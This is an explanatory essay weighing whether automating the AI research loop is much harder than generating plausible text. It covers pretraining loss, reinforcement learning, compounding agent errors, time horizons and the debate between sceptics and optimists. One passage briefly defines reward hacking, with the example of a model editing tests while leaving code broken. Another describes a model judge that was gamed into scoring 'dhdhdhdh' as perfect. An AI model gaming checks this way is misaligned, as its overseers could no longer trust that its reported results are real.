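# Whether automating AI research is much harder than generating plausible text

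## What the AI research loop is and how it differs from writing text

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. The systems that do this work today are large language models, programs whose basic skill is predicting text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. Research also requires choosing a question, designing and running experiments, judging the results, and using the findings that hold up to build a better system, from which the next round starts. This cycle is the AI research loop. Many forecasts about AI depend on how much harder it is to automate the loop than to generate plausible text, and part of the disagreement is about what "harder" means.

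### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages, starting with pretraining. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This repeats over trillions of tokens. People don't have to label the answers, because the text already contains them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that most other AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

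Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the sum with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for every token in the test text and average the results:

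loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30, and a probability of 1 contributes 0, so lower is better. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Its published figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These figures correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right next token.

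That change looks small for so large a difference in ability, but loss alone is a poor guide to ability. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Yet the models improved a great deal during the slower period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with nearly the same loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to what happens after pretraining.

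Training after pretraining is largely reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Much depends on where the score comes from. For ChatGPT, it came indirectly from people. OpenAI (2022) had human trainers rank alternative answers, trained a second model on the rankings, and used that model to do the scoring. By 2025 most of the attention had moved to automatically scored tasks, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. A persistent risk with these tasks is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by editing the tests and leaving the code broken.

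Developers can then turn the model into an agent, a language model that acts over many steps by running code, using tools and reading the results. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions and keeps it working. Raschka, who calls the scaffold a harness, says roughly that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it get at that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

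### What ChatGPT could do in November 2022

When ChatGPT launched, it read messages and wrote replies but was not an agent. It replied well enough that more than a million people tried it within a few days, according to Communications of the ACM, and it could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and object to false premises.

A sample conversation in OpenAI's launch post shows the limit, probably unintentionally. A user pastes in a fragment of a program and asks why an error never surfaces. ChatGPT asks for more context, then suggests that a channel, which carries messages between parts of the program, is never closed. It supplies a line of code to close it, but the user's fragment already contained an instruction to do that. The reply reads like good debugging advice, and ChatGPT had no way to run the program and discover the mistake.

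The first limitation OpenAI listed for ChatGPT was that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". One reason was that reinforcement learning at the time had "no source of truth". Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) similarly described the tool as having "no yardstick for assessing accuracy". Developers have since given their models a source of truth wherever a program can check their answers. How much of AI research this covers depends on the tasks researchers do.

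### One change to a training recipe, from idea to verdict

Economists who track automation use O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its entry for computer scientists is not detailed enough to be useful for AI research, so the research group Epoch AI published a more detailed list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list divides the research and development work of a leading AI company into over sixty tasks, under six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

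A small example runs through all six. In training, a setting called the learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's weights. A common recipe lowers the rate along a smooth curve during the run, so researchers have to choose the run's length in advance. An alternative keeps the rate constant and averages the weights from several late snapshots of the model, called checkpoints. Raschka has compared both kinds of recipe on his own account. Suppose a team at an AI company wants to know whether the alternative would work well enough for its next large model.

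The team must first decide that the question is worth asking. It has a dozen other ideas and limited compute, the processing power it uses to train models and run experiments. It has to choose this idea over, say, a new way of filtering data before it has any evidence. Research taste is the ability to tell in advance which questions and ideas are worth pursuing.

The next step is to design an experiment that could show the idea is wrong. The team has to decide how large the trial models should be and how many times to repeat each run with different random starting weights. It also has to tune the old recipe as carefully as the new one. Otherwise the new recipe may win only because the team tuned it more carefully.

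To build the experiment, someone writes the code that averages the checkpoints and sets aside test text that appears nowhere in the training data. A mistake here is serious because it is hard to notice. If some of the test text leaks into training, the run still finishes normally but produces a better score than it should.

Somebody has to monitor the experiments while they run. Epoch AI lists monitoring under this phase, along with keeping large computing clusters working and finished models available to users. If a machine fails or the loss suddenly jumps, the team has to decide whether to restart or carry on.

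Then the team has to analyse the results. Suppose the new recipe's loss is 0.004 lower than the old one's, but two runs of the old recipe that differ only in their starting weights are 0.003 apart. The gain may be real, it may be noise, or it may be real in a small model and vanish in one a hundred times larger, which the company can hardly afford to train twice to check.

Finally, the researchers report the finding to the group that controls the main training run, which adopts or rejects the recipe. If the group adopts it, every later experiment builds on it. If the group rejects it, a clear record at least saves the next team from repeating the work. Either way, the company's open questions have changed slightly, and someone has to decide again which one to pursue.

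AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 described much the same loop and reported that coming up with hypotheses is quick, while implementation takes most of the time. Six of them still stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that a failure at any part of the process can constrain the whole loop. OpenAI's agents write a great deal of research code but do very little high-level planning.

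Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person still directs the work and reviews everything, while at 4 the AI leads and a person supervises. The ratings are the group's own judgment. As a caveat to the whole scheme, Epoch AI notes that AI systems might make progress by routes that look nothing like a human research team's. For instance, they may never need to write a memo summarizing the main findings if they have other ways of sharing them with each other.

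### Two standards of success

Text is plausible if it resembles good text, but a research result has to be true, new, and of some use to the next round of research.

Two memos about the learning-rate experiment could recommend the new recipe in identical words, even if one was based on sound runs and the other on runs affected by the leak of test text into training. The memos would be equally good as writing, and rereading them would not reveal which was sound, because the difference lies in what happened on the machines. The bad memo would also do more damage than a bad essay, since later work builds on it. If a company adopts ten changes, each with an independent 90% chance of being a real improvement, the chance that all ten are real is only about 35%.

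Another difficulty is that research has to produce new results, while pretraining rewards a model for matching what somebody has already written. But matching text can also require working things out. A model best predicts the last line of a calculation by working out the answer, so a good enough predictor of text has to get many things right. How far this ability extends to research is one of the main disagreements between people who think research is a different problem from writing and people who think it is the same problem at greater length.

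Some research tasks can be scored automatically, such as making a piece of code run faster or lowering the loss on a fixed compute budget. The learning-rate question can be scored this way too, but someone still has to judge whether that test text was the right thing to measure and whether a result from small models will hold for a large one. Open-ended research has no fixed measure of success, so the researcher must decide what evidence would answer the question. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, calls tasks "messy" when they have vague specifications, require a lot of background knowledge, involve other people, or have outcomes that are hard to measure. The report notes that such tasks are drastically underrepresented in tests of AI because clean tasks are easier to set and mark.

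### Help, automation and self-improvement

AI can take part in the loop to very different degrees, and writers use the same terms for different degrees. At the low end, AI helps people do research, and the factor by which it raises their output or speed is called uplift. At the high end of AI R&D automation, AI systems do all of the research and engineering without needing a human at any step.

The British government's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* of November 2026, describes AI research as partly automated. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The institute says full automation is often called recursive self-improvement. Others use the term more loosely, including Linch (2026), who applies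 it in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* to what AI companies are doing now.

In stricter usage, automated AI research is distinct from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that are in turn better at building the next. An automated laboratory could produce a series of models, each better at translation or chess, without any of them being better at research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wen and colleagues (2026), similarly argues that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement. It finds that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, can improve the way they produce later ones.

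Even true recursive self-improvement does not necessarily accelerate. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation does research 20% faster than the last. If the improvements needed for each new generation are also 10% harder to find, the next two generations take 11 months and then about 10, so progress speeds up. If they are 30% harder to find, the next two take 13 months and then about 14, so progress slows down. Wen and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown self-improvement that accelerates reliably. The AI Security Institute leaves the question open and gives reasons why progress could speed up or slow down.

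The idea that the AI research loop would accelerate goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes his argument from the mid-1960s. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good started from a machine that already surpasses people, so his argument leaves open how hard it is to build one. He also gave no reason why each round of design should take less time than the one before.

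### Four readings of "much harder"

Someone who says automating research is much harder than generating text may be making any of four claims, and some of these could be true while others are false.

The claim that automating AI research is much harder than generating plausible text may mean that AI systems will run the whole research loop only long after they learned to write. The usual measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. OpenAI says it already has a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That would be five years and four months after ChatGPT's release, which may seem long or very short depending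 on what one expected in 2022.

The claim may instead be about kinds of ability. A model could write perfect prose and still lack something that research needs, such as research taste, the ability to spot results that are too good to be true, or the ability to learn on the job. Toner and colleagues observed in January 2026 that AI systems could work only with what was in their training data or what someone supplied for the task, whereas human researchers build up skill over a career.

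A third possibility is that the ability to do research is of the same kind as the ability to write text, but much harder to train. A model learning to predict text is corrected at every token, while one learning to do research may get a single assessment of its work after several weeks, and even that may be wrong. How much this matters depends on sample efficiency, or how well a system learns a new task from limited data. If it is high, a modest number of research projects might be enough to train on. Otherwise, developers will need an enormous number of them or a training method that nobody has invented yet.

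The last reading is about the inputs research needs besides intelligence, and has little to do with what the model can do. A system as able as the best human researcher would still have to wait for its training runs to finish, and it could not run its experiments all at once when each depends on the outcome of the one before. As Linch points out, AI assistance speeds up the research work but does not by itself provide more chips or more data; physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have built the bomb in half the time. The general rule, known in computer science as Amdahl's law, is that the steps that cannot be sped up come to limit the whole process.

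People combine these claims in ways that are easy to miss. Someone who worries mainly about compute may expect models to match the best researchers quite soon but still predict slow progress afterwards. Someone else may be convinced that research taste is a separate ability but think one good training idea could supply it next year.

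## The case that research is a different and much harder problem

A person can find AI agents very useful and still think that research is a different kind of work from anything they do well. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take roughly this view in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in August 2026. They accept that agents make progress where a program can check success, and they expect more of it, for example in making AI systems run faster. But much of AI research gives no immediate sign of success. A researcher has to try a promising idea, notice that it is failing, abandon it, and perhaps try something unconventional. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that rising scores on checkable tasks will lead to "broad RSI or explosive progress" (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

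They hold this view tentatively. Their new evidence is two case studies in which experts rejected papers that agents had written, and they don't yet know whether recursive self-improvement requires open-ended research. They also say that being known for one side of this debate could affect how they run a study, so they recruited collaborators who did not all share their expectations.

Two other people supplied some of the view's best arguments in 2025 and have since moved away from it. One is Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an agent one could employ like an intern was about ten years off (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). The Decoder reported that by January 2026 he thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, and that in February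 he still thought they needed people for direction, judgement and taste. In March he described automating research at the leading companies as "just engineering", though more complex at their scale, according to Fortune (2026). He then joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses its model Claude to speed up pretraining research (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026).

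The other is Patel himself, who complained that models do not learn on the job. Patel (2025) gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does. He has since reversed his conclusion about research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He still describes models as lacking basic learning abilities (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026), but he now thinks AI can do AI research without them because so much of that research can be scored.

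### The missing record of failed attempts

A language model learns from what people write down, and researchers mostly write down what worked, so a model can be trained on every paper in the field and still learn very little about how people do research. A paper on the learning-rate recipe would give the final settings and a graph. It would probably omit the runs that crashed, the ideas the team dropped after a day, and whatever made someone suspicious enough to find the leak in the test data. Some of this know-how is also tacit, meaning that researchers could not fully explain it if asked.

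Karpathy noticed the same gap in code. He had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines that build a simple ChatGPT-like system from start to finish. Programmers write such a program in chunks rather than from top to bottom, and the finished files don't show the order. Patel compared training agents that operate a computer to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980, a comparison he borrowed from the company Mechanize. You would have run short of data however much compute you had.

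AI companies can pay experts to supply some of the missing record. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars that go to experts who write questions, answers and worked reasoning for models to learn from. Millidge took the expense as a sign that models still lack the core of learning, and lengthened his forecasts slightly. Agents also produce logs, which preserve the dead ends that a paper would omit. Narayanan and Kapoor's team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs of two agents to find out why they had failed.

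It is less clear that such logs make good training material. Karpathy warns that a model's reflections on a text can each look fine but be nearly the same across ten attempts, so a model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse. Logs of real experiments seem safer, because the results come from running the experiments rather than from the model's habits. Still, they record the work of agents that are not yet good researchers. The missing record is a serious obstacle to learning research by imitation, but a smaller one to learning by trial and error, if enough trials can be run.

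### Slow and expensive feedback

Karpathy criticised reinforcement learning as "sucking supervision through a straw" because it gives a model only a single score for an entire attempt. In his example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem, and three reach the right answer. Training then makes everything in those three attempts more likely, including the mistaken steps.

An attempt at a maths problem might take a minute, while a trial of a new training recipe might occupy 100 chips for three days. A hundred such trials would use 30,000 chip-days and yield a hundred results, some of them wrong. Patel argued similarly in 2025 that an agent given a two-hour office task has to work for two hours before anyone can see whether it succeeded.

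The natural remedy is to grade the work at every stage, and developers have tried using another language model as the judge. Karpathy recalled a training run in which the judge suddenly began to give perfect scores. The answers started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was absent from the judge's training data and that it happened to rate as certainly correct. Developers can train the judge on that string, but he expected it to make similar mistakes on other answers.

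Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in reply to Patel's June 2025 essay that people also learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He wrote that models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but that they are improving at both, and he regards these as differences of degree.

Millidge later offered a reason why such thin feedback works better than it sounds, in a September 2026 discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's Chinese account, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), he argued that imitation makes a model match every token of an example, whether or not it matters, while a verdict of right or wrong conveys only the part that matters. Karpathy's straw may therefore accurately describe a fairly good method.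 But the method needs somebody who can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and on a research question that can be the hardest part.

### Compounding errors

Suppose that a project has *n* steps, that each goes right with probability *p* independently of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the result. Then:

chance of success = *p*^*n*

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, but completes 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. To complete 1,000 steps 37% of the time, it needs 99.9% reliability per step, so work that is ten times as long requires roughly a tenth of the error rate. Karpathy called such improvements a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% takes about as much effort as going from 99% to 99.9%. He thought his team at Tesla had got through two or three nines in five years.

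The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions understate what a competent agent can do. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and corrects 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and it completes 100 steps without one about 90% of the time.

The steps are also not independent, since an agent that misunderstands a project will tend to make mistakes throughout it. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its projects and 98.1% on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it completes about 53% of projects with 100 steps and about 30% of those with 500. The simple formula, which assumes independent steps, gives 0.7% for 500 steps.

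Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned the compounding argument into a model that data could contradict. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used results from the research organisation METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes that a person would need and not those on the clock. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so each agent has a half-life, T50, which is its 50% time horizon:

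chance of success on a task of length *t* = 2^(−*t*/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third of its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For 99%, it should be about a seventieth. METR had estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data. That ratio is about a quarter rather than the predicted third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

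Ord's model treats a long task as a chain of parts that must all succeed, and assumes that an agent's earlier results don't affect its chance of success on the next part. Ord noticed that people did not fit this model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so their success rate at twelve hours should have been about 6%, but it was more than 20%. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the results may simply combine people of different ability.

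AI agents turned out not to fit it either. Gus Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to change during a task. Written in terms of the half-life, it is:

chance of success = 2^(−(*t*/T50)^κ)

With κ equal to 1, this is Ord's model. With κ below 1, the risk falls as the work goes on. Hamilton got a value below 1 for every AI model and about 0.37 for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the finding in February 2026 and gave up the constant rate. He put the usual value for agents at about 0.6. The formula then gives these chances of success for workers who all have the same half-life:

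| | κ | Task a tenth as long as the half-life | Task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 1 | 93% | 0.1% |
| Typical AI agent | 0.6 | 84% | 6% |
| People | 0.37 | 74% | 20% |

So agents do much better on very long tasks than simple compounding implies, though not as well as people with the same half-life. On short tasks, agents are less reliable than simple compounding implies. With κ at 0.6, the longest task that an agent completes 99% of the time is less than a thousandth of its half-life.

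A falling risk of failure doesn't prove that agents repair their mistakes, because mixing easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern, as Ord warned in 2025. Hamilton adds that METR's longer tasks tend to be harder, and that METR's own curve fits about as well as his. According to Ord, the two curves' estimates of how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability differ by a factor of twenty. More capable models have a lower risk of failure throughout, but Hamilton found no sign that their risk falls more steeply as they work, which favours the sceptics. If κ measures the ability to recover from errors, that ability had not clearly improved.

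Agents can recover from mistakes most easily when their work is easy to check. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast how agents would perform by the end of the year on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicted that they would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person years or even decades, but 90% of the time only on tasks that take hours or days. If that is roughly right, the argument that errors compound over long tasks is weak for work that a program can check. The argument is stronger for mistakes that nothing flags, such as test text leaking into the training data.

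### No score for choosing the question

Once a team has decided to lower the loss on a fixed sample of text, an agent can try thousands of ways to do it. Deciding whether that loss is worth lowering is a different problem. In the years after 2013, many AI researchers trained agents to play games, which have excellent scores to optimize. Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI during part of that period, now calls this a misstep. Useful agents first needed what a model learns from predicting text, and researchers could not have discovered that by improving Atari scores.

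In the September debate, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, drew on the same history. According to 张, O'Neill's example of open-ended science was OpenAI researcher Alec Radford's decision to train a model to predict the next token across a huge amount of text. O'Neill credits that decision to intuition rather than optimisation.

Patel answers that AI research has unusually good metrics. One is loss on unseen text, which is what pretraining tries to lower. Researchers could also measure how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Methods that do well on one metric also tend to help elsewhere. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation.

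This is a good answer where the measure is already known. But much of the progress in the years after GPT-4 came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, so an automated researcher that optimized only pretraining loss would have missed it. Patel's other tests reflect his own judgement of what intelligence includes. He was replying to Cindy Wu, who had objected that turning a vague aim into a measure that a model cannot game is most of the work. She may be right, but this may not slow research much. Researchers choose new measures far less often than they improve on old ones, so a few people could choose the measures while agents did everything else. Research would then not be fully automated, but it could still be very fast.

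### Every success changes the problem

A model trained on a million translations has seen many that resemble the next one. In research, a solved problem no longer needs solving, and its solution changes what researchers work on next, so the training data always describes an earlier state of the field. For example, if a team adopts checkpoint averaging, its old results on tuning the learning rate become a less reliable guide, because they came from models it trained differently.

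Karpathy ran into a small example of this problem while building nanochat. He had written his own routine to synchronize eight chips during training, and the coding models kept trying to use the standard component instead. He said they were "not very good at code that has never been written before", which is the kind of code AI researchers are trying to write. He said this about two months before agents, by his account, crossed a threshold of coherence, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

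People cope with new situations by learning as they go. To show that language models lack this ability, Patel imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher writes better instructions for the next student. No one would learn to play this way, but it is roughly how users teach a language model. In his December 2025 essay, he used this limitation to dispute the idea that an automated researcher would invent a better way to learn. People have worked on that problem for most of a century, and he found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve it.

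Learning on the job remained an unsolved problem in August 2026, though others had expected it to be solved sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that it may be easier than it seems, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, thought that it mostly requires giving models better access to the right information. But O'Neill reported in September 2026 that after several hundred small updates by imitation, models start to lose general abilities.

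Greenblatt's reply holds up better because it does not depend on solving the problem first. He expected AI systems to automate AI research before they learn on the job as efficiently as the best people do. Developers can make up for inefficient learning with far more data and compute, and what they train into one model is available to every copy. They also release new models every few months, each of which can learn from recent work. On this account, changing problems delay the automation of research and make it much more expensive, but they do not make research a different kind of problem.

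### What would count against the view

The view would be impossible to refute if its holders could relabel every success as a scored task afterward. To guard against this, Narayanan and Kapoor give agents the questions behind unpublished papers and ask the original authors to judge the results. They plan to repeat the exercise regularly. If agents began to pass such tests on many topics, without special training for each, it would be hard to maintain that research needs something their training does not supply. The evidence would be especially strong if the agents passed after abandoning a first approach that was not working.

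A system that passed that test would still not be running the AI research loop, because people would have chosen the questions. Millidge thinks the main difficulty is getting a system to repeatedly set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and set the next goal without going badly wrong. If a system did this for several rounds and each new model was broadly better than the last, sceptics should change their minds.

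Narayanan and Kapoor could also be right that open-ended research is much harder but overestimate how much it matters. If agents that can only improve a score produced broad and accelerating progress anyway, the difficulty of open-ended research would no longer be a reason to expect slow progress.

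## The case that research is the same problem at greater length

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark grants that AI systems cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but he still expects them to take over their own development. He thinks AI research is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. In his view, AI that can do this incremental work could keep improving itself, though more slowly than if it also had original ideas.

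Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently worked at OpenAI, made an earlier and bolder version of the case in June 2024, in "II. From AGI to Superintelligence", part of *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to match the most original researchers too. Clark argues mainly that research needs little genius, while Aschenbrenner argues that more training will give AI that genius, so either argument could be wrong without the other being wrong.

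### Research as engineering

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026), the AI policy writer Dean Ball imagines an AI company with 1,000 research staff, 800 looking for improvements to the current kind of model and 200 looking for new kinds. Both groups design experiments, run them and write up the results, and much of this is software work. Ball cites Dario Amodei's estimate that a company's researchers make its compute about four times as effective each year. Most of that comes from small and medium gains in the model's design, its training data and the tools around it. Seventy improvements of 2% each would multiply to a factor of four, and the checkpoint-averaging recipe could be one of them.

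Clark tells the field's history in much the same way. Researchers take a system that works, enlarge some part of it, see what breaks, fix that and enlarge the system again. Ideas like the transformer are rare. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) puts even more weight on scale and describes new algorithms largely as discoveries along the way to bigger computers.

Aschenbrenner adds that many of the celebrated ideas were simple. With a residual connection, for example, a layer with input *x* computes *f*(*x*) + *x* instead of *f*(*x*). Another idea corrected an earlier rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. He estimates that this correction made training at least three times as efficient.

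I would expect a sceptic to be unmoved by the plus sign, and reasonably so.

The formula takes seconds to type, but you can't tell from its length how many other small changes people tried and dropped first. A simple idea is easy to test once someone has proposed it. That helps an agent that can test thousands of ideas, but it doesn't settle how the agent should choose them.

AI research has a practical advantage over most sciences because it happens inside computers. Aschenbrenner contrasts it with biology, where automation might have to wait for laboratory robots. A small training run can return a loss figure within hours, and an agent can read the figure and start the next run without human help.

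### Why length might be the main difficulty

In The Transcript Desk's spring 2026 interview, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki argues that long tasks and hard-to-judge tasks are largely the same problem, though sceptics usually treat them as separate. Suppose a mathematician has a year to prove a theorem. Other experts can check the finished proof, but on the first morning she has no way to know whether to look for a counterexample, try an easier case or read up on a neighbouring field. That decision is about as open-ended as research gets, and an AI system that could finish such projects would already be making decisions of this kind well.

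If Pachocki is right, developers mostly need to teach models to judge partial progress. He expects some of that ability to come from pretraining, because a model that has read enough finished and half-finished work learns roughly what a good partial result looks like. For example, a model needs some grasp of what a result implies to predict the rest of a sentence that begins "the gain disappeared once we tuned the old recipe, which suggests". Reinforcement learning can then strengthen habits that lead to good final outcomes, such as checking a surprising number before building on it.

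Pachocki gives a similar answer to the complaint that models do not learn on the job. Models already learn from the instructions, examples and results in their context, and he regards reinforcement learning as a way to make them better at it. He calls continual learning "exactly what we are working toward". This answers only part of the complaint, because what a model learns this way is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it.

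His argument about length also has a gap. The year-long proof eventually turns out to be right or wrong, and training can use that result to improve even the choices made on the first day. A decision to study one question and ignore another may never produce such a result. Someone would have to wait to see whether later research used the answer, and still wouldn't know what the neglected question might have yielded. So training on long tasks should help with open-ended ones, but it may not be enough.

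Pachocki is more dismissive of the claim that models only match patterns and so cannot discover anything. He points to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and to OpenAI's bots for the video game Dota, which came up with new strategies. Clark, however, thought that no machine insight in the ten years since AlphaGo's most famous move, move 37, had been as impressive. Later in 2026, after OpenAI's AI had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, he wrote that AI was competing in areas where people had thought creativity mattered.

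### Why chat came first

Chat needed more than pretraining, just as long tasks later needed a new kind of training. In Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner credits human feedback with making ChatGPT usable. He writes that in OpenAI's earlier research, people rated a small model with this training as highly as one more than 100 times larger without it. But the training used short tasks, where a person could read two answers and say which was better.

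Aschenbrenner assumed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week of work comes to 240,000 tokens. He estimated that models in 2024 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently, or a few minutes' worth of thought. Beyond that, they strayed from the task or got stuck. He suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach them to make plans, notice their errors and search among possible solutions.

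OpenAI was already working on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Pachocki recalls a night in mid-2023 when a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him the company could scale up their training. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. By Clark's summary of METR's estimates, the time horizon of leading models rose from about 30 seconds with GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours in early 2026. On this account, research agents came later than chatbots because developers had to invent another stage of training and then pay for it.

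Aschenbrenner published his diagnosis three months before o1-preview came out, which makes it more convincing than an explanation given afterwards, although he may have had some idea of what was coming from his time at OpenAI. Sceptics can also accept this history. Pachocki himself acknowledges that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, so both sides can explain why agents learned to write software before they learned to choose research questions.

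### Trials in place of taste

Ball concedes that models often "fall down altogether" when they have to generate interesting hypotheses, but he questions whether they need to. A researcher with a good idea could have large numbers of automated junior researchers try variations of it. Clark goes further and suggests that software can also decide which settings to vary. An early example is neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs.

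Suppose that one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, compared with one in fifty of an agent's. If each trial uses one chip for a day, the agent needs an average of 50 chip-days per success and the researcher needs 5. That difference would be negligible for a large AI company.

The agent will also collect more false successes. Suppose the test catches 80% of real improvements and passes 5% of useless changes by luck. Out of 1,000 ideas each, the results would be:

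| | Real improvements that pass | Useless changes that pass | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher (1 in 5 ideas works) | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| Agent (1 in 50 works) | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| Agent, after testing its 65 passes again | about 13 | 2 or 3 | about 16% |

A second round of only 65 trials removes most of the damage, provided the errors in the two rounds are independent. If test text has leaked into the training data, a useless change could pass both times.

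An agent cannot try everything. A training recipe with 20 settings and five possible values for each has about 95 trillion versions, so any search needs research taste, or an equivalent, to choose which ones to try.

Aschenbrenner answers that agents can learn taste from the trials. He describes an intern at a leading AI company who kept proposing experiments, and a senior researcher who said he could already predict the results, an intuition he had built up over years of experiments. Developers could train a model to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments, far more than any person could run in a career. This is more plausible than replacing taste with brute force, at least for questions that resemble the experiments in the training data. It would help less with a new kind of model, because there would be few past results to learn from.

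Aschenbrenner also asks readers to imagine 100 million automated copies of Alec Radford, the researcher whose intuition O'Neill praised. So his forecast of very fast progress assumes that AI will do routine work and also acquire the kind of intuition that sceptics think it lacks.

### Whether AI has only done the easy part

AI researcher Herbie Bradley replied to Clark that models may take over junior researchers' work without acquiring taste or the ability to put together a long-term research agenda, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Pachocki's working habits fit this description. The Decoder reports that over a weekend AI now does experiments that used to take him a week of coding, but that he would not let it design a whole complex system.

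In *Self-sustaining AI viruses; pacing AI progress; confusion about AI and creativity*, Clark takes the objection seriously. He calls the experts' rejection of the two agent-written papers in Narayanan and Kapoor's study a somewhat bearish signal for short timelines. It reminded him of an experiment at Anthropic in which agents made good progress on a safety problem only after a person gave them promising directions.

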